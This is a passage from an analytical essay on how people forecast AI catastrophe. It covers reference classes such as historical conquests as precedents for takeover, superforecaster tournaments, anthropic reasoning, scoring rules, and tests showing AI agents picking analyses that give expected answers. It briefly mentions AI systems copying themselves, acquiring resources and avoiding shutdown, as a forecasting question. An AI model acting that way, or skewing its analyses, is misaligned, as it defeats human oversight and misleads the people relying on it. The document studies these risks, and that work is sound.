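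Those who fear AI often compare it to a more powerful group of people. Kokotajlo used three conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue that a small group can take over a much larger society without an enormous advantage in technology. The three cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because he chose men who had succeeded. That choice leaves out cases like Ethiopia, which defeated an invading Italian army in 1896, and Japan, which modernised quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. A base rate would need a list of encounters compiled without regard to how they ended. It would also have to account for how much epidemics and local allies contributed to the conquests in the Americas.

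Transfers of power give an even wider range. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 (75%) led to war, though historians dispute many of his cases. If the class also included elections in which a government handed over to its opponents, the rate would fall close to zero. AI systems don't fit either version well, because they are neither foreign states nor opposition parties, and they currently depend on people for electricity and chips.

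The reference class that best fits the definition of transformative AI is also the smallest, since only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed society on that scale. With no catastrophe in either case, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of one in the third. Neither case clearly supports a benign forecast, because whether people ended up "broadly better off" depends on how many generations later one measures. Skeletal remains suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, and British workers' wages lagged behind output for decades during the industrial revolution.

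Transformative AI has so little precedent that a forecaster may reasonably conclude that no reference class deserves much weight. She should still publish the list of classes she considered. If her starting figure is 2%, readers can then see that she got it by favouring industrial accidents over great-power wars, and can ask her why.

### What Pinker and Alexander compare

A public dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how people choose comparisons when they are arguing against an opponent. The psychologist Steven Pinker had been publicly sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience, but he defended his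 view that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

One of Pinker's arguments is that the scenarios wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that the comparison is sound. Psychologists who tested rats and primates found that an animal that does well at one mental task tends to do well at others, and that some species are smarter overall than others. AI models show the same pattern. He cites Ruan and colleagues, who predicted new language models' scores from curves and found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also expects OpenAI's GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, because GPT-6 is more intelligent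 than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word.

Alexander then uses Pinker's past doubts as a reference class. He writes that in 2019, 2022 and 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. The 2022 discussion involved a puzzle about counting trophies on a table. GPT-3 couldn't solve it, but GPT-4 later solved such puzzles easily. Alexander concludes that each generation of AI will probably beat the last until progress levels off, and that nobody has a good argument that this will happen just below human ability.

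Three predictions by one person are a small reference class, and an opponent picked them because they had failed. Even so, they agree with the wider record, in which forecasters mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of Pinker's first letter, reports that he admits he underestimated language models. It also reports his argument that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Alexander's record of GPT models doesn't refute that argument, because a list of ever more capable models supports the forecast that AI will become smarter than people, but not the separate premise that such an AI would harm them.

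Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker's much longer reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens by pointing out that this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, according to a betting market. The comparison shows how large Alexander's estimate is, but it is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. Traders set Rubio's odds with their own money and will learn the outcome in 2028, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

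### What forecasters said in 2022

Harford notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by asking for measurable predictions with a deadline, then waiting to see if they were right. He adds that this method doesn't work well for human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different approach with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity and discussed them in teams, with prizes for good explanations. For questions that would take decades to settle, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

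The results are now four years old. Forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report these median estimates for the year 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

| By 2100, AI causes… | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| the death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

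Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who calls predictions a form of power, considers forecasters clueless on this subject. She still makes a forecast herself, because she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else, and much of the disagreement was about which part of the past to use. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the teams' written reasons. Forecasters who gave higher risks pointed to the rapid development of AI over the last decade or two. Critics answered that this relied too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. But the longer view didn't always favour slow progress. One team's worried members based their case on 78 years of improvement in data processing.

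Months of discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI by 38%. Among the AI experts the spread grew by 35%, though only nine of them answered that question.

The superforecasters' low figure for extinction could mean that they expect powerful AI to be fairly safe, or that they doubt it will arrive by 2100. They gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists. If AI can cause extinction only after that point, their 0.38% implies that AGI, once it arrives, has about a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. If extinction would require AI powerful enough to cause such growth, the same 0.38% implies a chance of about 13%. These calculations are rough because they divide one median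 by another. Still, the difference matters for anyone who cites the 0.38% as a reason to expect a benign transition. A forecaster who later decides that transformative AI is much more likely than she thought should raise her estimate of extinction, unless she also decides that such AI is much safer, which is unlikely.

The superforecasters also contradicted themselves in the same survey, giving that burst of growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100. The 2100 figure should be at least as high, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. People who predict elections well may still struggle to reason consistently about small probabilities, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

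Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Williams reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July of that year. That result would favor a rival forecast of 25% by about eleven to one. This is a good reason to distrust base rates drawn from the long-run pace of technology when a recent trend is much faster, but a weaker reason to distrust base rates in general, because a different reference class, such as how quickly AI had mastered earlier tests, would have suggested a higher probability.

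The same miss gives little information about catastrophe. If each group had spread its risk of a catastrophe evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the AI experts would have put the chance of one by now at 0.6%, and the superforecasters at 0.1%. Four years without a catastrophe favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.005, so they barely test either group's forecast.

The gap remains in newer surveys. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That is well above the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave, but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive without control.

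Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give such figures no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that no validated method produced the numbers, which make vague intuitions look like measurements. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence. They exempt other kinds of forecasts from this criticism, and Narayanan advises the institute's current panel, LEAP. Their argument applies equally to a 99% chance that everything will be fine, since that number comes from the same methods. A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and its decision will imply some view of the risk.

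### The record that survivors keep

Human extinction creates a problem for base rates that no other outcome does, because nobody would be here to count it if it had already happened. Anyone who looks back will therefore find no extinctions, whether the past was safe or extremely dangerous.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people will tend to underestimate the frequency of disasters such as giant asteroid impacts, because a planet that had recently suffered one might have no observers to study it. To apply the argument to AI, suppose the risk of extinction over some decade was either 1% or 90%. In both cases, everyone alive at the end of the decade would see that humanity had survived, so that observation can't help them tell which risk they faced.

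One objection is that the first argument takes survival for granted and so ignores the evidence that survival provides. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad illustrates this. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that they meant to miss, since it is much more likely if they did. In the same way, a person at the start of the decade would have had a 99% chance of living to see a clean record if the risk was low, and a 10% chance if it was high. Seeing a clean record therefore favours the low risk by a factor of 9.9. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues along these lines, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

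*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) presents a way to limit the effect of selection bias on estimates of how likely natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, are to wipe out humanity in a given year. If that chance is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is about e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were higher than 1 in 87,000, humans would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting that long, and if it were higher than 1 in 14,000, less than one in a million. The real rate is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

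They then allowed for the missing observers by assuming that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the past. They calculated the chance of a 200,000-year record among species that reach this step before dying out. A species in great danger must reach it quickly or die out first, so its scholars would usually look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, even though only species that survive can study their past.

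In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, the step that produces observers has the same small chance of happening each year. However small that chance is, the 10% limit on yearly extinction risk loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The method would fail if observers always needed a fixed period close to 200,000 years to appear, because then every observer would find a record at least that long, whatever the risk. The researchers judged that survivorship was unlikely to change their limits much. They also compared the limits with the lifespans of other mammal and human-like species, whose extinctions people can observe.

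None of this covers AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their method gives no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face. Applying the same arithmetic to the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop would rule out only risks above about 1 in 30 a year, which still allows a 28% chance of extinction in the next decade. And AI couldn't have killed everyone in most of those years, so we would have survived them whichever side is right about the firing squad.

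Lists of failed doomsday predictions have the same weakness. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to list it, so every extinction prediction on a list is one that failed. A sceptic can avoid most of this problem by counting predictions of lesser disasters, such as famines, wars and financial crashes, which leave people alive to check the predictions.

Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that takes a similar approach to AI. AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, compared with 8.5% by 2050 for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. By observing the smaller losses, people will know in a few years whether the estimates for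 those were too low or too high. Any errors would help people judge the estimates for large losses only if small and large losses have the same causes. For example, a faulty medical chatbot might kill a thousand people without making an attempted AI takeover any more likely.

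## Using opponents, independent analysts and scores

A forecaster can carry out almost every check described so far alone, but she then decides by herself which models belong in a series, which reference classes a reasonable person might use and which objections need an answer. Other analysts would make some of these decisions differently, and readers need to know how much that would change the forecast.

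### Running every reasonable analysis

A forecaster can start alone by running every analysis she could defend instead of picking one, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The engineer in the invented example at the beginning had misalignment scores of 12, 30, 21, 24 and 10%. She dropped the first because it came from a research model and the fourth because it came from a preview. She could also have kept either or both, so there are four possible trend lines.

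| Models in the line | Change per release | Line reaches zero by |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.0 points | twenty-third model |
| Without the preview | −1.8 points | thirteenth model |
| Without the research model | −5.7 points | eighth model |
| Without either | −6.5 points | seventh model |

The engineer published only the bottom row. The full table would have shown her readers that the score falls in all four versions and that most of the difference between them comes from the research model. They could then have debated whether a research model belongs in the series. The decline also depends heavily on the newest model, because a line through the first four scores rises by 2.7 points per release.

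The share of analyses that agree is not a probability, because anyone can raise it by adding more versions of the analysis they like. If the engineer tried ten ways of weighting the scores and left out the research model each time, most of her analyses would show a steep fall.

METR has published some of this spread for its own work, including its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. When it tested the modelling assumptions behind its time horizons in March 2026, its correction was small compared with the confidence intervals for recent models. But the test used the same tasks, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research work suggests that the choice of tasks can matter far more.

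### Seventy-one teams, one dataset

Several teams working independently will think of choices that one analyst would miss. They may also reveal whether analysts' preferences affect their findings.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same survey data to determine whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

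Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau put the gap at 0.085 points, enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by each year's net arrivals. Other participants graded descriptions of the methods without seeing the results, and on average they gave both groups lower marks than they gave moderate teams.

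This evidence that preferences influence analysis is unusually direct but shaky. The organisers could not assign opinions at random, and only nine teams opposed immigration. Without the adjustments, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was only 0.033 points.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the original paper's numbers but did not find support for its conclusion. They found that its coding of disciplines had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that those estimates contradicted its theory. With different coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter article about their comment, adds that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline. The original paper doesn't explain why that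 adjustment should reveal a link that barely appears in the raw data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was simply false and that their conclusions needed no correction.

Both sides had also run a multiverse, meaning all the analyses they considered reasonable. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a statistically significant effect in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were the original analysis and two close variants. The multiverses didn't settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about which analyses were reasonable.

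They also used a lenient standard of significance. *The new rule in economics*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the original paper starred results with p-values below 0.10, rather than the usual 0.05, and that the reply starred results below 0.20. A commenter answered that 0.10 has been normal in economics for decades. The post's more useful point is that an estimate too noisy to pass any threshold is still evidence about the direction of an effect, as long as nobody has selected it. The two sides were arguing about whether anybody had selected the estimate.

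One reader of the newsletter doubted the design for another reason. Some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare, so not every supporter of immigration wants to find that it increases that support. Anyone running an AI version of the experiment would need to ask each team which result it would welcome, since a hopeful safety researcher and a hopeful investor might welcome different ones.

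Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) also found a link between politics and findings when they compared economists' predicted politics with their published estimates on subjects such as the minimum wage. Economists they classed as liberal reported estimates more favourable to government intervention, though other differences between the economists could explain some of this.

A reader of one team's paper from the immigration experiment could not have guessed how different the other 70 answers were, whatever caused the spread. Anthropic or METR could learn a lot by giving a dozen outside teams the same misalignment data. They should also ask the teams to log every analysis they try, because nobody recorded the analyses that researchers discarded in the immigration experiment.

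### Opponents who read the same material

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a decisive test together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Independent teams, by contrast, may never speak to one another. Designing the test together keeps either side from choosing one that only its own theory is likely to pass. For example, in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 people in the United States to test three hypotheses about political ideology and reluctance to change one's mind.

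In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. They read the same material, debated it, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median superforecaster spent about 80 hours on this and the median expert about 31.

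The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

The questions the researchers found would not narrow the gap much either. One of the best was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

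The groups agreed much more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would do severe harm and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe.

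The two groups' views barely moved closer together after weeks of shared reading, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they had seen different evidence. Selection could still have played a part, because people who read the same documents can choose which ones to take seriously.

The remaining gap also doesn't prove that either side was biased. If both groups read a report and agree that it is twice as likely to exist if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't, the concerned group should move from 20% to 33%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%. Both updates are correct, but the gap in percentage points grows. Shared evidence makes forecasts converge only if there is enough of it to outweigh the groups' starting points, and 2023 offered little evidence about superhuman AI.

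The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them for their disagreement, so we also can't infer how most people would respond. Even if the two never agree, an opponent can help a forecaster before she registers her forecast by naming data series she left out and results that should worry her.

Opponents who read together will get further if they know what kind of disagreement they have. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Reading together can settle a factual premise, such as whether misalignment scores have fallen, but is much less likely to settle a causal one, such as whether the methods that lowered those scores will work on a superhuman model.

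### Arguing the opposite case

A forecaster without a willing opponent can try to imagine one. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this on students who supported or opposed capital punishment. The students read about two studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and the other finding that they didn't. In an earlier experiment, students had judged the study they agreed with to be better done, and both sides had become more convinced of their views.

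This time the researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students judged the two studies more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar in 1980 with general-knowledge questions. People's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong, but not after they wrote down reasons why it was right.

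Listing more reasons why a forecast could be wrong does not always help. In experiments that Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker published in 2002, people listed either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found the task difficult and were afterwards more convinced than those asked for two that the real outcome had been inevitable. Similarly, a hopeful forecaster who struggles to think of a tenth reason to expect a catastrophe might conclude that there is little to worry about.

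These experiments measured how people judged studies, trivia answers and past events, so nobody knows how well the exercise works for forecasts decades ahead. But the exercise takes almost no effort, and the question from the 1984 experiment applies directly to AI data. For instance, OpenAI's researchers could have asked it before they suggested that false positives might explain GPT-5.5's bad test results.

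### AI models as analysts

An AI model has no career to protect and owns no shares, so a forecaster might hope to use one as a neutral analyst. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether AI agents treat identical data the same way. Four agents received artificial medical records for 20,000 people and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were identical across runs except for the exposure's label, which was COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or "exposure X".

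In these data the exposure caused cancer, and a correct analysis showed that it nearly doubled the odds. An agent could shrink the effect or make it disappear by mistakenly adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure and could be results of it. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 66% of the runs about vaccines and 6% of the runs about alcohol.

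The main experiment had 1,800 runs and also covered election fraud and the chance that an invasion would succeed. In all three subjects, agents were most likely to answer yes when they had already thought that answer plausible. Some of this is reasonable, because it should take stronger evidence to conclude that a vaccine causes cancer than that alcohol does.

Yang built a second set of medical records to distinguish reasonable caution from selection. In these records the exposure was harmless, but the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. With the first set, GLM-5.2 had made the mistake in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. With the second, it made the mistake in 20% of the alcohol runs and never for vaccines. A fixed approach to follow-up visits can't explain this reversal. The model seems to have chosen whichever method gave the expected answer, although Yang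 calls this evidence only suggestive.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the mistaken method in either set, though the label still affected its conclusions about election fraud. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the gap between its rates of "yes" for alcohol and for vaccines fell from 88 to 54 points. It is therefore safer to have an AI agent run a fixed list of analyses than choose the list. A forecaster can also repeat the relabelling test by giving an agent her misalignment scores twice, first under their real name and then as defect rates from a factory.

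Asking a model directly for a probability creates a different problem. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total was too high by an average of 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it was too low by 5 and 8 points respectively.

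Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the other two pessimistic based on a score that can't support those labels. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it doesn't distinguish success from failure. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 60% and failure 50% or the reverse. An optimistic model that gave every plan a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score zero. The score may mostly reflect a tendency to give high numbers to whatever the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama also suggest looking at the two answers separately, which could help, but they base their count of optimistic models on the sum.

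Their results show that a model's probability can depend on which way someone asks. When they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic, its average answer fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its 10-point excess. The excess vanished for every model when the question stated the base rate, but then the model only had to repeat the number. There is no agreed base rate for a benign transition, so anyone who asks a model how likely one is should at least ask separately how likely it is not to happen, and distrust both answers if they don't add up to 100%.

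Consulting several models may not help much, because they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, if the models are equally accurate, averaging three of them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)). This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of averaging, because part of the correlation comes from chance, which affects all forecasters' errors in the same way. For example, three forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will all miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction.

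Models may also be poor at predicting progress itself. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen, and none did much better than chance. The models' predicted dates were also between 5 and 36 months too late on average. This is partly a selection effect, because the test included only advances that had appeared by March 2026. It left out advances that a model expected in 2025 but that still haven't happened, and including those early predictions would have reduced the average delay.

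### Scoring probabilities

Human and AI forecasters can also compete on accuracy. One measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On Spiro's 568 questions, the Metaculus community averaged 0.084 and the three models averaged between 0.161 and 0.183. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

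The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, she should expect a score of:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on what she reports, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. If she reports 2% to sound reassuring, she expects 0.192. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. It gives a worse expected score to a forecaster who knowingly shades her numbers, but it can't help her notice when hope has changed what she believes. In the experiments on wishful thinking, money for accuracy helped mainly when people could use it to gather better evidence.

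For a single unlikely event, even a proper score can mislead readers. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance, another gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.04, so the second is a hundred times as bad. But the likelihood ratio, which compares the 98% and 80% chances they gave to no catastrophe, is only 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A reader who had trusted both equally should now put 55% on the first forecaster's view and 45% on the second's.

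If the two forecasters had made the same forecasts about ten independent dangers and none had occurred, the evidence would favour the first by about 7.6 to 1. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so no one can build up a record of transitions. A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by ten to one, but it might leave no survivors to score the forecasts.

Forecasters can build long records on questions about what AI will be able to do, but these records test only the first premise of the hopeful argument, that a trend will continue. If two forecasters have predicted every benchmark equally well, but one gives a benign transition a 90% chance and the other gives it 40%, their scores can't help a reader choose between those estimates.

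Organisers could reduce this problem by also scoring forecasters on how companies and governments respond as AI capabilities grow. They might ask whether a company will keep a safety promise when a rival releases a stronger model, or whether a government will act within six months of a serious incident. The answers will be known within a few years and are relevant to how societies respond to danger. But skill at these questions may not carry over to forecasting the outcome of transformative AI either, if a superhuman system causes problems of a kind no one has seen.

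### Bets on the end of the world

A bet can show whether someone believes a forecast enough to risk money on it. Because nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, the sceptic has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030.

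Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky amounts to a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to repay an ordinary bank loan after the end of the world either, so the terms depend on the interest rate he could get elsewhere as well as on how likely he thinks doom is. A reader therefore can't work out his probability from the contract. Caplan also had to trust that Yudkowsky would save enough to repay him.

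People can settle bets on less final outcomes, such as the wager on AI's effects that deBoer offered Scott Alexander. Hopeful forecasters have a small advantage in these bets. If the transition goes well, they can enjoy their winnings in a rich and peaceful world, whereas a pessimist who wins a bet on mass unemployment may not get paid because her opponent has lost his job. She will therefore want better odds, which an onlooker could mistake for a lack of conviction.

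### Predicting other people's answers

Organisers can reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 tournament. This lets them pay people within months rather than waiting until 2100. The method assumes that careful people who study a question will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth oneself.

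In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates gave a 20% chance that someone will create one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. No agreed test exists for subjective experience in a computer, so people may never agree on which forecasts were right, even after those dates have passed. The survey also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts about timing and about public belief in digital minds, and anyone with the responses can check those predictions as soon as the survey closes.

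Peer prediction can't detect an error that the whole group shares. Caviola and Saad recruited participants partly through digital-minds research groups, and they acknowledge that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds plausible or important. A participant might have good reasons to put the chance of digital minds by 2030 at only 2%, but to score well on peer prediction she has to predict that the group will answer 20%. A less thoughtful participant who believes 20% and assumes that everyone agrees with him will score perfectly.

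A more elaborate method rewards answers that prove more popular than the group expected. Drazen Prelec and colleagues demonstrated it in 2017 with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more popular than the group predicted, so the method picks it as the right answer. The method depends on a minority who know the truth and also know that most people don't. Nobody knows how the AI transition will turn out in the way that some people know a state's capital, and hopeful and worried forecasters may each believe that they are the informed minority.

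The choice of participants can also determine what counts as a good prediction. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the 11 sceptics had a median of 0.12% and the 11 concerned participants had a median of 20%. If every sceptic had answered below every concerned participant, one extra person would have decided which group the overall median fell in. Anyone rewarded for predicting that median would have needed to know how many people from each group were taking part. Organisers who use peer prediction to estimate the chance of a benign transition should therefore recruit people regardless of what they expect, and publish the hopeful and worried participants' answers separately.
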